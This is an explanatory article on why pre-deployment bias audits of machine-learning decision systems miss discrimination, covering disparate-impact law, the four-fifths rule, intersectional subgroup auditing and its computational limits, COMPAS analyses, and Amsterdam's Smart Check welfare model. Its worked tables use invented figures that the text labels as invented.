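# Limits of pre-deployment audits for discrimination in machine-learning decisions, and the role of individual appeal

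## How decision systems are tested for discrimination and how people challenge their decisions

A pre-deployment audit for discrimination is a test that an organisation runs, or pays someone else to run, on a decision system before it is used to make decisions about real people. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which software derives rules from records of past cases. Employers, lenders and public bodies use those rules to help decide who gets an interview, a loan or a benefit. The audit should show whether some groups fare worse than others while the organisation can still change the system cheaply. Contestation, a later safeguard, is any challenge that an affected person makes to a decision, whether through a complaint, a lawsuit or an appeal (a formal request for someone to review the decision and change it).

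Audits have so far made more progress than appeals. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2025) associates bias audits mainly with the design and development of a system, and explanation and appeal with its use on individuals. Vendors of hiring software now routinely audit for bias and advertise this to clients. Campaigners have found it much harder to get organisations to offer meaningful procedural protections.

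### One application, from form to refusal

Nadia, an invented applicant, is 54, came from abroad as an adult and applies to her city for a housing benefit. The city turns her form, and what it already holds about her household, address and earlier claims, into features, the separate facts that a model takes as input. The model was trained on several years of old applications that investigators had marked as faulty or in order. It gives her application a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that it contains a fault. Applications below the city's threshold of 0.6 go straight to payment, and the rest go to an official. Nadia scores 0.64. The official can see that the system flagged her but not why. The official asks for twelve months of bank statements, gets eleven, and refuses the benefit.

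An auditor working before launch looks mostly at the middle of this chain. The obvious method is to run old applications through the model, apply the threshold and compare the results across groups. The auditor should also question the training records. If investigators used to look harder at immigrants, they will have found more faults among immigrants, and the model will repeat the pattern. The auditor cannot examine the official's conduct, because the official has not yet handled any flagged files.

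Nadia's appeal starts from a refusal letter that cites a missing bank statement, so the reviewer will probably look for the bank statement. Both the auditor and the reviewer may miss how the flag changed the official's behaviour, which led to a good part of her trouble.

### Treatment, impact and proxies

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the central statute in American employment law, covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected attribute. The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes it as intentional and notes that a claimant may use data to prove it. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not the harm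 was intended. The close equivalents in European law are direct and indirect discrimination.

An unequal result does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination, because the employer may be able to justify it. *Select Issues*, guidance issued in 2023 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, set out the usual order of questions: whether the practice disproportionately excludes a protected group; if so, whether the employer can show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity; and, if the employer can, whether an alternative would work about as well and exclude fewer people. The guidance also warned employers that they could be liable for a vendor's tool even if the vendor had wrongly assured them that it was sound.

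Nadia's benefit would fall under other statutes, but the same concepts apply. If the model used her country of birth as a feature and raised her score because of it, that would be disparate treatment. If the city deleted that feature, the model would still have her years at the current address and number of dependants, and either may serve as a proxy. A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about a protected attribute.

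Combinations of features are harder to find because features interact, meaning that the effect of one on the output depends on the value of another or on the context. A recent move might barely change the score of an applicant who lives alone but sharply raise the score of one with five dependants. An auditor who started with an applicant who lives alone and has not moved recently, then varied the two features one at a time, would find almost no effect.

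### Five measures from one table

Suppose the city tries its model on 300 old applications whose true state it knows. The figures are invented.

| Outcome | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at once, application in order | 140 | 48 |
| Paid at once, application faulty | 20 | 20 |
| Flagged, application in order | 20 | 16 |
| Flagged, application faulty | 20 | 16 |
| All applicants | 200 | 100 |

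The same counts yield all the common measures.

| Measure | Definition | Born in the country | Born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of the group that receives a given decision, here payment at once | 160/200 = 80% | 68/100 = 68% |
| Impact ratio | Selection rate divided by that of the most selected group | 80/80 = 100% | 68/80 = 85% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags as a share of everyone in the group | 20/200 = 10% | 16/100 = 16% |
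| False positive rate | Wrong flags as a share of those who should not get one | 20/160 = 12.5% | 16/64 = 25% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags as a share of all flags in the group | 20/40 = 50% | 16/32 = 50% |

The false discovery rate is the same for both groups: half of the flagged files have nothing wrong with them, wherever the applicant comes from. The false positive rate differs, because a person from abroad whose application is in order is twice as likely to be flagged as such a person in the other group. The false positive share shows a smaller gap because its denominator also includes people with faulty applications, who are more common in the second group of this example.

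In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, and found that its false positive rate for Black defendants was nearly twice that for White defendants. Narayanan points out that COMPAS did satisfy other statistical criteria, which may be incompatible with equal error rates. He thinks any such criterion is at best a sign that something in the wider system may be discriminatory, and that designers should never treat it as a constraint to satisfy.

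The selection rate is also easier to compute, because it requires only a list of decisions. Computing the false positive rate requires knowing which of the paid applications were in order, and a city that investigates only flagged files will not know that.

### The four-fifths rule

The impact ratio became prominent through a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC adopted in 1978. According to the official text (EEOC, 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a rate above that threshold as such evidence. In the 2023 guidance's worked example, 48 of 80 White applicants and 12 of 40 Black applicants pass a personality test. The rates are 60% and 30%, so the ratio is 50%, well below the four-fifths threshold.

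Nadia's group, at 85%, is above the four-fifths threshold, but by too little to matter much. Under the Guidelines, smaller differences can also count if they are statistically and practically significant, and a large difference may mean little if the numbers are small. In the invented table, chance alone would produce a gap of twelve points only two or three times in a hundred. The result also depends on which decision is counted. If flags are compared instead of payments, the rates are 20% and 32%, and the ratio drops to 62.5%, below four-fifths, even though the people and the decisions are the same. In 2023 the EEOC called the rule "merely a rule of thumb" and warned that it might not accept compliance as sufficient.

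Other provisions of the Guidelines can also let a discriminatory model go unexamined. If the whole selection process shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually do not expect an employer to evaluate its separate parts, so a biased score can escape review if a later human stage offsets it. The Guidelines do not apply to discrimination by age or disability. They have employers keep records by sex and by race or ethnic group, whereas the 2023 guidance extended disparate impact to combinations such as Asian women. A system can fail a test for adverse impact on Asian women even if it passes separate tests for women and for Asian applicants.

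The rule is also losing its official standing. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal opinions within the US Justice Department, concluded that the EEOC's interpretations of disparate impact, including the Guidelines, relied on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Justice Department announced that these interpretations had pressured employers into racial discrimination. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* then reported that the plan to rescind the Guidelines had gone to the White House for review, and TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, on a British business site, dates a 2–1 vote for rescission to 8 December 2026. Rescission would not itself remove liability for disparate impact, which Congress wrote into the statute, and Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advised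 employers in July to keep monitoring for disparate impact. The retreat extends beyond employment. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the department will now treat a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional.

### Who checks, and when

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, define an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, for the sake of accountability. Auditors can count as independent even if they work for the same company, provided they are separate enough from the engineers. They typically begin by looking for possible harms and the people who might suffer them, then settle on a standard (the four-fifths rule is one of the paper's examples), measure the system against it and report. The groups and the standard are therefore chosen before anything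 is measured. Audits can take place at any point in a system's life, but a pre-deployment audit takes place before real officials use the system on real applicants.

Monitoring by the operator starts after launch. The city could recompute its table every month on live applications. This might reveal a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to train or test the model and the cases it is used on. The city would still be choosing which measures to compute and which groups to compare.

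In an outside investigation, a regulator, journalist or researcher who does not work for the operator chooses the question, but usually has less information. Birhane and colleagues note that auditors without a contract struggle to get the information they need and risk corporate retaliation when they publish. Regulators have legal powers but still need a reason to investigate one organisation before another. For American employers, that reason often came from annual reports on the race, ethnicity and sex of their workforce, which the EEOC had collected since 1966. On 8 December 2026 it voted 2–1 to stop collecting them, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports might encourage discrimination and that investigators could still subpoena the data. Kalpana Kotagal, the dissenting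 commissioner, replied: "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove."

A person can challenge a decision without a dataset or a chosen measure of discrimination. Nadia knows things about her case that no auditor does, for instance that her bank closed the branch that held the missing statement. But she does not know how the city treated other applicants.

### One person's remedy and everyone's

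If Nadia wins her appeal and the city pays her, she has an individual remedy, which is a correction or compensation for one person. A systemic remedy changes the system or provides redress for everyone it harmed. For example, the city might retrain the model or reopen every file the model flagged in the same way. Which remedy a complaint can lead to depends heavily on procedure. Until recently, US federal employees with similar grievances could bring a class complaint, one claim on behalf of many, to the EEOC. NPR reports that under a new rule the commission will no longer consider these complaints, and that employees must take them to federal court. Employees can still bring individual complaints to the commission, but those who succeed wait an average of 962 days for relief.

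Narayanan lists a few systemic remedies, including Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener with a gender bias and changes by British police to a risk tool that disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He adds that none would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. This is some support for outside pressure in general, but weaker support for appeals, since publicity can force a change without anyone having appealed.

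### The argument for appeal as a corrective

The hope that affected people will find and repair what audits miss rests on five steps, each of which can fail separately.

1. An audit checks chosen groups, measures, data and conditions. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a critique from a machine-learning conference's blog, adds that the firm doing the choosing answers to the client who hired it, and so has a motive to pick measures that the system will pass. Auditors could choose more widely, however, and the gap may owe more to thrift than to anything inherent in testing.

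2. A learned model can discriminate outside the range of the audit. Models certainly respond to things that nobody would think to put on a list: Narayanan cites Retorio, a tool for analysing video interviews, which gave much higher scores to the same recording after testers digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. That a model can go wrong in this way does not establish how often systems in actual use do so at the expense of a protected group.

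3. The people harmed are placed to notice. They meet the system under real conditions and know the facts of their own lives. But a discriminatory refusal may look just like an ordinary one to the person who receives it, who may never learn that a model was involved.

4. They can challenge the decision. *Fairness Audits as Theater* would make this a right, with review by a human who has the authority to override the system. Legal rights to such review differ from place to place, and the people who most need a benefit may have the least time and money to fight for it.

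5. Their challenges correct the system as well as their own case. A run of successful appeals from people like Nadia would give the city both evidence of a fault and a reason to look for its source. It could also pay each of them and leave the model exactly as it was.

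## A model that passes every single-attribute test and still fails a subgroup

Auditors often compare groups by one protected attribute at a time, such as women with men, then older applicants with younger ones. These comparisons can miss harm to a subgroup defined by a combination of attributes, such as women over 50. Suppose an employer tries out a screening model on 400 applicants, with these invented results.

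| Selected by the model | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Younger | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| All ages | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The model selects 50% of men and 50% of women, and 50% of both older and younger applicants, so each single-attribute test gives an impact ratio of 100%. But it selects 20% of older women and 80% of older men, a ratio of 25%. The low rate for older women doesn't show in the overall rate for women because the high rate for younger women offsets it.

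A model that gave fixed points for age and fixed points for sex could not produce this table, because it requires an interaction in which being older helps a man and hurts a woman. Decision trees and neural networks learn interactions without being programmed to, which is much of their appeal. The effects don't have to cancel exactly for a model to pass both single-attribute tests. If the model selected 70% of older men, 40% of older women, 50% of younger men and 70% of younger women, both single-attribute ratios would be 92%, well above four-fifths, while the ratio between older women and older men would be 57%.

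American courts faced this problem long before machine learning. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) cites *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over a seniority system that harmed Black women hired after 1970. The court would not let them sue on behalf of Black women specifically, and the judge worried that protected classes would multiply. Some regulators now ask for audits of combined attributes (New York City's hiring audits combine sex with race or ethnicity), but the model in the table would still pass an audit that leaves out age.

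### Features that form a proxy only together

Similar arithmetic can hide a proxy. Suppose two yes/no features, A and B, are independent, and a protected group consists of everyone with exactly one yes, a relation called "exclusive or" (XOR).

| | B = no | B = yes |
|---|---|---|
| A = no | 100 people, none in the group | 100 people, all in the group |
| A = yes | 100 people, all in the group | 100 people, none in the group |

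Suppose a protected group consists of everyone with a yes on exactly one of two features, A and B. Suppose also that half of the people with a yes on A belong to the group, as do half of those with a no, and that the same holds for B. Neither feature then correlates with membership, but together they determine it. A model that refuses everyone with exactly one yes refuses the whole group and nobody else, without having the protected attribute as an input. An auditor who checked the features one at a time would clear both.

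Comparing outcomes by group reveals the problem immediately, because the model selects 0% of one group and 100% of the other. But the auditor can make that comparison only if someone recorded who belongs to each group, whether or not the model uses that information as an input.

Perfect XOR relations must be rare in real data. A model with hundreds of features is more likely to combine many of them into a rough estimate of group membership, and the same check on single features would miss much of that too.

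Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that even a comparison of outcomes can miss bias, because a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the biases cancel in the totals. Ferrara proposes that the auditor instead compute how much each feature contributed to each decision, then train a second classifier to guess people's group from those contributions alone. If it guesses better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently, even where their selection rates are equal. That conclusion seems too strong for most legal purposes. If one group has more work experience than another, and the model rewards experience identically in both, the contributions will still differ. The method also requires training data that records people's group.

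### Fairness gerrymandering and the weighting by size

The pattern in the first table is usually called fairness gerrymandering, a term Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) took from the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party. It can be deliberate or accidental. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, they propose requiring fairness across a very large collection of subgroups at once.

For each subgroup, the auditor computes α, the subgroup's share of the population, and β, the gap between the model's overall selection rate and its rate for the subgroup. The model satisfies the definition if α × β ≤ γ for every subgroup in the collection, where γ is a chosen tolerance. Older women in the first table make up a quarter of applicants, and their selection rate is 30 points below the overall 50%, so α × β = 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075. The model fails if γ is 0.05 and passes if γ is 0.1. In a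 second version of the definition, β compares false positive rates, and α counts only subgroup members whom the model should not flag.

The collection cannot include every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect model would then count as unfair to the subgroup of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the collection to subgroups that a simple rule can describe. The rule might be a conjunction, such as "older and female and disabled", or a linear threshold, which includes everyone whose weighted sum of attributes is above a cut-off.

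They multiply by size because nobody can estimate a rate reliably in a tiny group. But if a subgroup makes up 1% of applicants and the model rejects all of them, β is 0.50 and the product is 0.005, a tenth of the stricter tolerance above, so the disparity passes. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, object that the definition may therefore fail to protect small subgroups from severe unfairness, and that researchers who limit the subgroups they check to make computation feasible risk introducing gerrymandering themselves. The survey also describes differential fairness, which compares every pair of groups regardless of size. In principle this protects small groups, but their rates still have to be estimated from a handful of people.

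### Why auditing is as hard as learning

With many attributes, the auditor has to search for the harmed subgroup. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a well-studied task. An agnostic learner searches a fixed family of rules for one that predicts some label, without assuming that any of them is correct. A weak agnostic learner only has to find a rule that beats a coin toss by some margin. Here is the argument for a model that selects half of all applicants.

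1. The auditor strips each record down to the protected attributes and attaches the model's decision as the label. The auditor does not need the model's other inputs and may not even know what they are.

2. If the model mistreats a subgroup, membership of the subgroup helps to predict the decision. In the first table, the rule "reject older women, select everyone else" agrees with the model on 80 of the 100 older women and 180 of the other 300 applicants, or 65% overall. The proof guarantees agreement of at least 50% plus the product α × β, here 57.5%.

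3. The reverse also holds. If a rule agrees with the model's decisions 50% of the time plus some margin, then either the people it marks or the people it leaves out form a subgroup whose product is at least half the margin. The rule above has a margin of 15 points, so there must be a subgroup with a product of at least 0.075, which is exactly the older women's figure.

4. A program that is good at finding predictive rules is therefore good at finding harmed subgroups, and the other way round. To audit false positives, the auditor runs the same procedure on only those people whom the model should not flag.

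Because of this equivalence, computational limits known from learning theory also apply to auditing. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are data on which no algorithm can solve the auditing problem in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even for subgroups defined by conjunctions or linear thresholds.

So no auditing program can be both fast and guaranteed to work on every dataset, however many attributes the dataset has. A particular audit may still be easy. With ten yes/no attributes, a laptop can check every conjunction. The hard datasets may also be unlike any that an employer holds, and engineers routinely train models on problems that are intractable in the worst case. Since the equivalence between auditing and learning holds for each dataset, a learning method that works well on the employer's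 data will also audit well there.

The hardness matters more when an audit finds no harmed subgroup than when it finds one. If a heuristic auditor (one that uses a method without guarantees) names a harmed subgroup, anyone can confirm it by counting, but if it names none, it may have missed one. Hsu and colleagues note that the linear regressions used in this line of research offer no guarantee even in principle. An organisation that wants to certify its model as fair is therefore relying on the less reliable result, that the audit found no harmed subgroup.

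### An auditor and a learner play against each other

Kearns and colleagues tested such a heuristic on the Communities and Crime dataset, which has 1,994 records and 122 features. Each record describes an American community using figures from the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police forces and the FBI's crime reports for 1995. The task is to predict which communities fall in the top 30% for violent crime, so a model that always predicts "low" is wrong about 30% of the time. The researchers treated 18 features as protected, including the shares of several racial groups, their average incomes and their presence in the local police.

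The experiment is a game of many rounds. In each round, a learner fits a linear classifier to all 122 features, and an auditor uses regression on the 18 protected ones to look for a subgroup with an unusual false positive rate. If the subgroup's product exceeds γ, the learner incurs a penalty for it from then on. Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. The resulting models ranged from an error of about 21% with no measured unfairness to an error of about 12% with a product of 0.025. That product could mean a false positive rate 25 percentage points away from the overall rate in a subgroup whose low-crime communities make up a tenth of the dataset.

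The experiment shows that the search is feasible with 18 continuous attributes, and that the trade-off with accuracy can be steep. It is weaker evidence about decisions on people, because each record describes a community and the researchers measured error and unfairness on the same data they trained on. "No measured unfairness" means only that a regression found none.

### Too few people in the cells

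Ten yes/no attributes divide a population into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. A conjunction can also ignore an attribute, as "older and disabled" ignores sex. Each attribute therefore has three settings, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions, including the one that ignores every attribute and covers everyone. A computer can check them all quickly, but the auditor soon has too few people to test. Ten thousand test records would average fewer than ten per cell.

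Suppose a subgroup has 50 people and the model selects 25 of them. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. If the comparison group's rate is 60%, the true impact ratio could be anywhere from 60% to above 100%. The auditor would need 200 people in the subgroup to halve the interval. The number of comparisons is also a problem, because an auditor who tested every conjunction at the usual 5% level could expect up to about 2,950 false alarms from a model that treated everyone alike.

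Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculate when a subgroup is too small for a test to detect a difference. If the model refuses 30% of people overall, at least six people in a subgroup of ten must be refused before the difference is significant at the 5% level. If it refuses 40% overall, the number is eight, and at 50% it is nine. If it refuses 90% overall, the difference is not significant unless the subgroup has at least 35 members and all of them are refused. This last case is worrying because many employers turn down nine applicants in ten, and a model could reject all 34 older disabled women who applied without the audit finding a significant difference.

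Auditors who ignore sample size can report violations on weak evidence and miss gaps that are statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues trained models on the COMPAS data and a census income dataset, split each dataset at random 20 times, and compared their test, which accounts for sample size, with a fixed limit of ten points on the gap in selection rates. For one small subgroup in the COMPAS data, the gap exceeded the fixed limit in roughly half of the splits, but their test never found enough evidence of a violation. In the census data, a large subgroup had a statistically significant gap that fell within the fixed limit. Their procedure tests one subgroup at a time, so an auditor who ran it on thousands would still have to correct for the number of tests.

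The number of records an audit needs can grow much more slowly than the number of subgroups. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compare two populations, such as the people a model selected and the people it rejected, and find the combination of attribute values whose share differs most between them. In the first table, older women are 10% of those selected and 40% of those rejected, a discrepancy of 30 points. The number of records needed for a given precision grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. With ten attributes, their formula still calls for about 19,000 people in each population to guarantee, with 90% confidence, that the true maximum is no more than ten points above the measured one. The formula is a worst-case bound, and smaller samples will often be enough.

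The saving leaves small subgroups less protected, much as the definition of Kearns and colleagues does. If a subgroup makes up 1% of applicants, and the model selects half of all applicants but nobody from the subgroup, then the subgroup makes up 0% of those selected and 2% of those rejected. A test that allows a ten-point margin would not flag this two-point difference.

Němeček and colleagues find the worst conjunction without listing every candidate by using mixed-integer optimisation, a general technique for problems with yes/no choices. Hsu and colleagues had already warned about relying on mixed-integer solvers to show that no subgroup is harmed. The solvers get some of their speed from numerical shortcuts, and may report that no harmed subgroup exists when one does.

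### Scanning COMPAS for the worst-treated subgroup

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) presents Conditional Bias Scan, a method that searches for subgroups affected by bias and guards against false alarms. The auditor chooses a protected class, such as Black defendants, and a measure, such as the false positive rate. The method uses comparable people outside the class to estimate what each member's result would be if membership made no difference, then looks for the subgroup of the class whose actual results differ most from those estimates. Because the worst of a huge number of subgroups will look bad by chance alone, the method repeats the search on data in which any link with the protected class is random, and checks whether the gap in the original data is larger than the gaps found there.

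The researchers applied the scan to 6,172 defendants in the COMPAS data. They counted a score of 5 or more out of 10 as high risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. The scan found these statistically significant gaps, among others.

| Subgroup found | Comparison | Measure | Subgroup | Comparison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men (1,168) | Other men (1,433) | False positive rate | 44% | 19% |
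| Under 25, felony charge (403) | 25 or over, felony charge (1,583) | False positive rate | 55% | 29% |
| Men 25 or over, up to five prior offences (772) | Men under 25, up to five prior offences (641) | False discovery rate | 48% | 33% |

The finding about Black men adds little to what ProPublica had already shown, because their gap is 25 points and the gap between all Black and all non-Black defendants is 22. The finding about older men better shows the method's value. Overall, COMPAS scores meant much the same for older and younger defendants, so comparing the two age groups would not have revealed a problem. Yet nearly half of the older men with short records whom COMPAS rated high risk were not arrested again.

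Disparities in small subgroups remain hard to detect. Among women under 25 with no prior offences who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly rated 71% of the white women and 56% of the others as high risk. This 15-point gap is based on only 31 white women and 70 others, and the scan gave it a score of about 2, compared with 101 for Black men.

Boxer and colleagues also planted known biases in 100 partly synthetic datasets to test how well different methods recovered them. Their scan was more accurate than Multiaccuracy Boost and the auditor developed by Kearns and colleagues. Those two were almost as accurate when the bias affected a whole protected class, but did badly when it affected a small part of one. The test favoured the scan somewhat, because the planted biases followed the kind of attribute combinations that the scan looks for. Searching the COMPAS data takes about 90 seconds, so computing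 time is no reason to skip the scan. But the auditor must specify the protected class, have records of who belongs to it, and model the comparison group well. The measures in the table also require true outcomes, and rearrest is a doubtful substitute for reoffending if the police arrest some groups more readily than others.

### Scores that mean the same in every subgroup

Developers can build a model whose scores are reliable in all subgroups, instead of looking for harmed subgroups after the fact. A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so about 60% of people who score 0.6 turn out to have the predicted outcome. Multicalibration requires this within every subgroup in a large collection. In Nadia's city, 64% of immigrant women over 50 with a score of 0.64 should have faulty applications, and so should 64% of young men born in the country with that score. Hébert-Johnson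 and colleagues proposed the idea independently of Kearns and colleagues, and it faces the same difficulty of finding the subgroup on which the model is wrong.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows how much data this takes. For ordinary calibration, the number of records needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many. For multicalibration, it grows with the inverse cube, so halving the error takes about eight times as many. The paper proves that no algorithm can do better in general. The higher requirement applies when the collection of subgroups grows as the permitted error shrinks. For a short, fixed list of subgroups, halving the error still takes four times as many records.

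Multicalibration guarantees only accuracy, which leaves much discrimination in place. A multicalibrated score would still reproduce any bias in the city's old investigations, and multicalibration does not equalise false positive rates. When Boxer and colleagues raised both the true and the predicted risk of a subgroup, so that its scores remained calibrated, their scan for unequal error rates still detected the subgroup.

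### Guarantees for well-behaved data

The hardness results concern the worst case, so theorists have asked whether auditing becomes tractable when the data meet simplifying assumptions. Hsu and colleagues gave the first efficient auditing method with a guarantee for a large class of subgroups. It assumes that the protected attributes follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and that each subgroup consists of the people above the midpoint on some weighted sum of attributes. An auditor can test whether the data meet the assumptions the guarantee depends on. If they do and the method finds no harmed subgroup, that clean result, unlike most, comes with a proof, up to the chosen tolerance.

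The conditions are narrow. Sex and disability, at least as employers record them, do not follow a bell curve. A rule that cuts at the midpoint also always selects half the population, so it cannot single out the older women in the first table, let alone a small minority. Hsu and colleagues showed that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, auditing becomes intractable again when other cut-offs are allowed, even with Gaussian data. Even deciding whether a harmed subgroup exists, without identifying it, is intractable.

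Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, have since found that even in the favourable case, with subgroups cut at the midpoint, polynomial-time methods can tighten their tolerance only extremely slowly as the number of attributes grows. An auditor can still look for large disparities with a fixed tolerance, but should not expect better algorithms alone to make small ones detectable.

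An outside auditor may only be allowed to submit test cases to a closed model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) gives an algorithm that chooses comparisons as it goes and estimates disparities across several groups without reconstructing the model. It also allows for the possibility that the model's owner tampers with the answers depending on how the audit is going.

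### The attributes nobody recorded

Better algorithms can reduce queries or false alarms, but they cannot compare people on an attribute that is missing from the data. The records that American employers have kept under the Uniform Guidelines do not cover disability, so an audit based on them cannot test for discrimination against older disabled women.

Gohar and Cheng describe ways to train a model without recorded attributes, partly in response to privacy laws. Typically the developer tries to reduce the model's error for the group it serves worst, and estimates who belongs to that group from correlated ordinary features. This may well help people whose attributes nobody has recorded. But an auditor still needs some recorded cases to check that the estimate identified the right people, and the XOR example shows how wrong such an estimate can be if it uses features one at a time. Applicants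 usually know their own age, sex and disability, and some researchers now look for harmed subgroups among complaints and appeals instead.

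## Amsterdam's welfare model: corrected in testing, biased again in the pilot

Before launching a model to screen welfare applications, Amsterdam tested it using records of applicants' sex, age and nationality, which auditors often lack. The test showed a bias against immigrants and men, and the city corrected the bias against immigrants. In a pilot on live applications in 2023, the corrected model wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later analysed the results with the city's help. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that researchers have independently evaluated comparatively few public-sector systems in use.

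### What Smart Check was for

Amsterdam began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read every application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), investigators found no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The city wanted the model to take over the initial screening so that investigators would investigate fewer applicants and find problems with a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) says the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

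Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a contribution from each feature (and sometimes from pairs of features), so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 features, including applicants' assets, their earlier benefits and the number of addresses the city had on file for them. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

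The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled each case as "investigation-worthy" or not, and the city admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model could reproduce the caseworkers' biases. The records were also unrepresentative, because they covered only people the city had already decided to investigate. More than half carried the "investigation-worthy" label, whereas Lighthouse Reports found that caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people.

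### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share (wrong flags among everyone in the group) | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate (wrong flags among those who merited no investigation) | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |
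| False discovery rate (wrong flags among all flags) | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |

A defender of the model could cite the last row, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake, but a critic could cite any other row. Under the American four-fifths rule, which has no force in the Netherlands, the first row would count as evidence of adverse impact because the share of non-Dutch applicants who were not flagged (47%) was 72% of the share for Dutch applicants (65%).

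The disagreement comes from a difference in base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome that the model predicts, here an application that merits investigation. The false positive share and false positive rate in the table have the same numerator, so dividing the share by the rate gives the proportion of the group that merited no investigation. This is 53% (13.70/25.86) for Dutch applicants and 40% (17.68/43.88) for the others, so the base rates are about 47% and 60%.

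Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the model flagged 346, of whom 137 merited no investigation. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, it flagged 530, of whom 177 merited none. Mistakes made up a smaller share of the flags in the non-Dutch group, so its false discovery rate was lower. But its false positive rate was higher, because the model wrongly flagged 177 of the 403 non-Dutch applicants who merited no investigation, compared with 137 of 530 in the Dutch group.

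Lighthouse Reports had results for the training and test records, a trial before the pilot, and the pilot itself, but does not say which of these the figures come from. The high base rates suggest the training and test records. If so, the figures describe people whom the city had already picked out for investigation, and are a poor guide to ordinary applicants. But the figures could also come from the trial, because the 29% gap in false positive share is very close to the 30% gap that Lighthouse Reports gives for it.

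### Which measures can be equal at once

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools like COMPAS, derives an equation that holds for any yes/no classifier in any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR the false positive rate, FDR the false discovery rate, and FNR the false negative rate, which is the share of people meriting a flag who do not get one. Suppose that in both of Amsterdam's groups 36% of flags were wrong and the model missed half of the applications that merited investigation. With base rates of 47% and 60%, the false positive rates would have to be about 25% and 42%. The difference in base rates alone would produce a gap nearly as large as the one in the table.

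If two groups have different base rates but equal false discovery rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match across the groups unless the model makes no wrong flags or no correct ones. One of the two error rates can still match. Smart Check could in principle have had a false discovery rate of 33% and a false positive rate of about 36% in both groups, but only by catching different shares of the applications that merited investigation, for example 80% of the Dutch ones and 48% of the non-Dutch ones.

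Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and so do people who do not have it. All three can hold only if the base rates are equal or the features allow perfect prediction, and they can nearly hold only if one of those special cases nearly does. The theorem also applies to scores that human officials assign.

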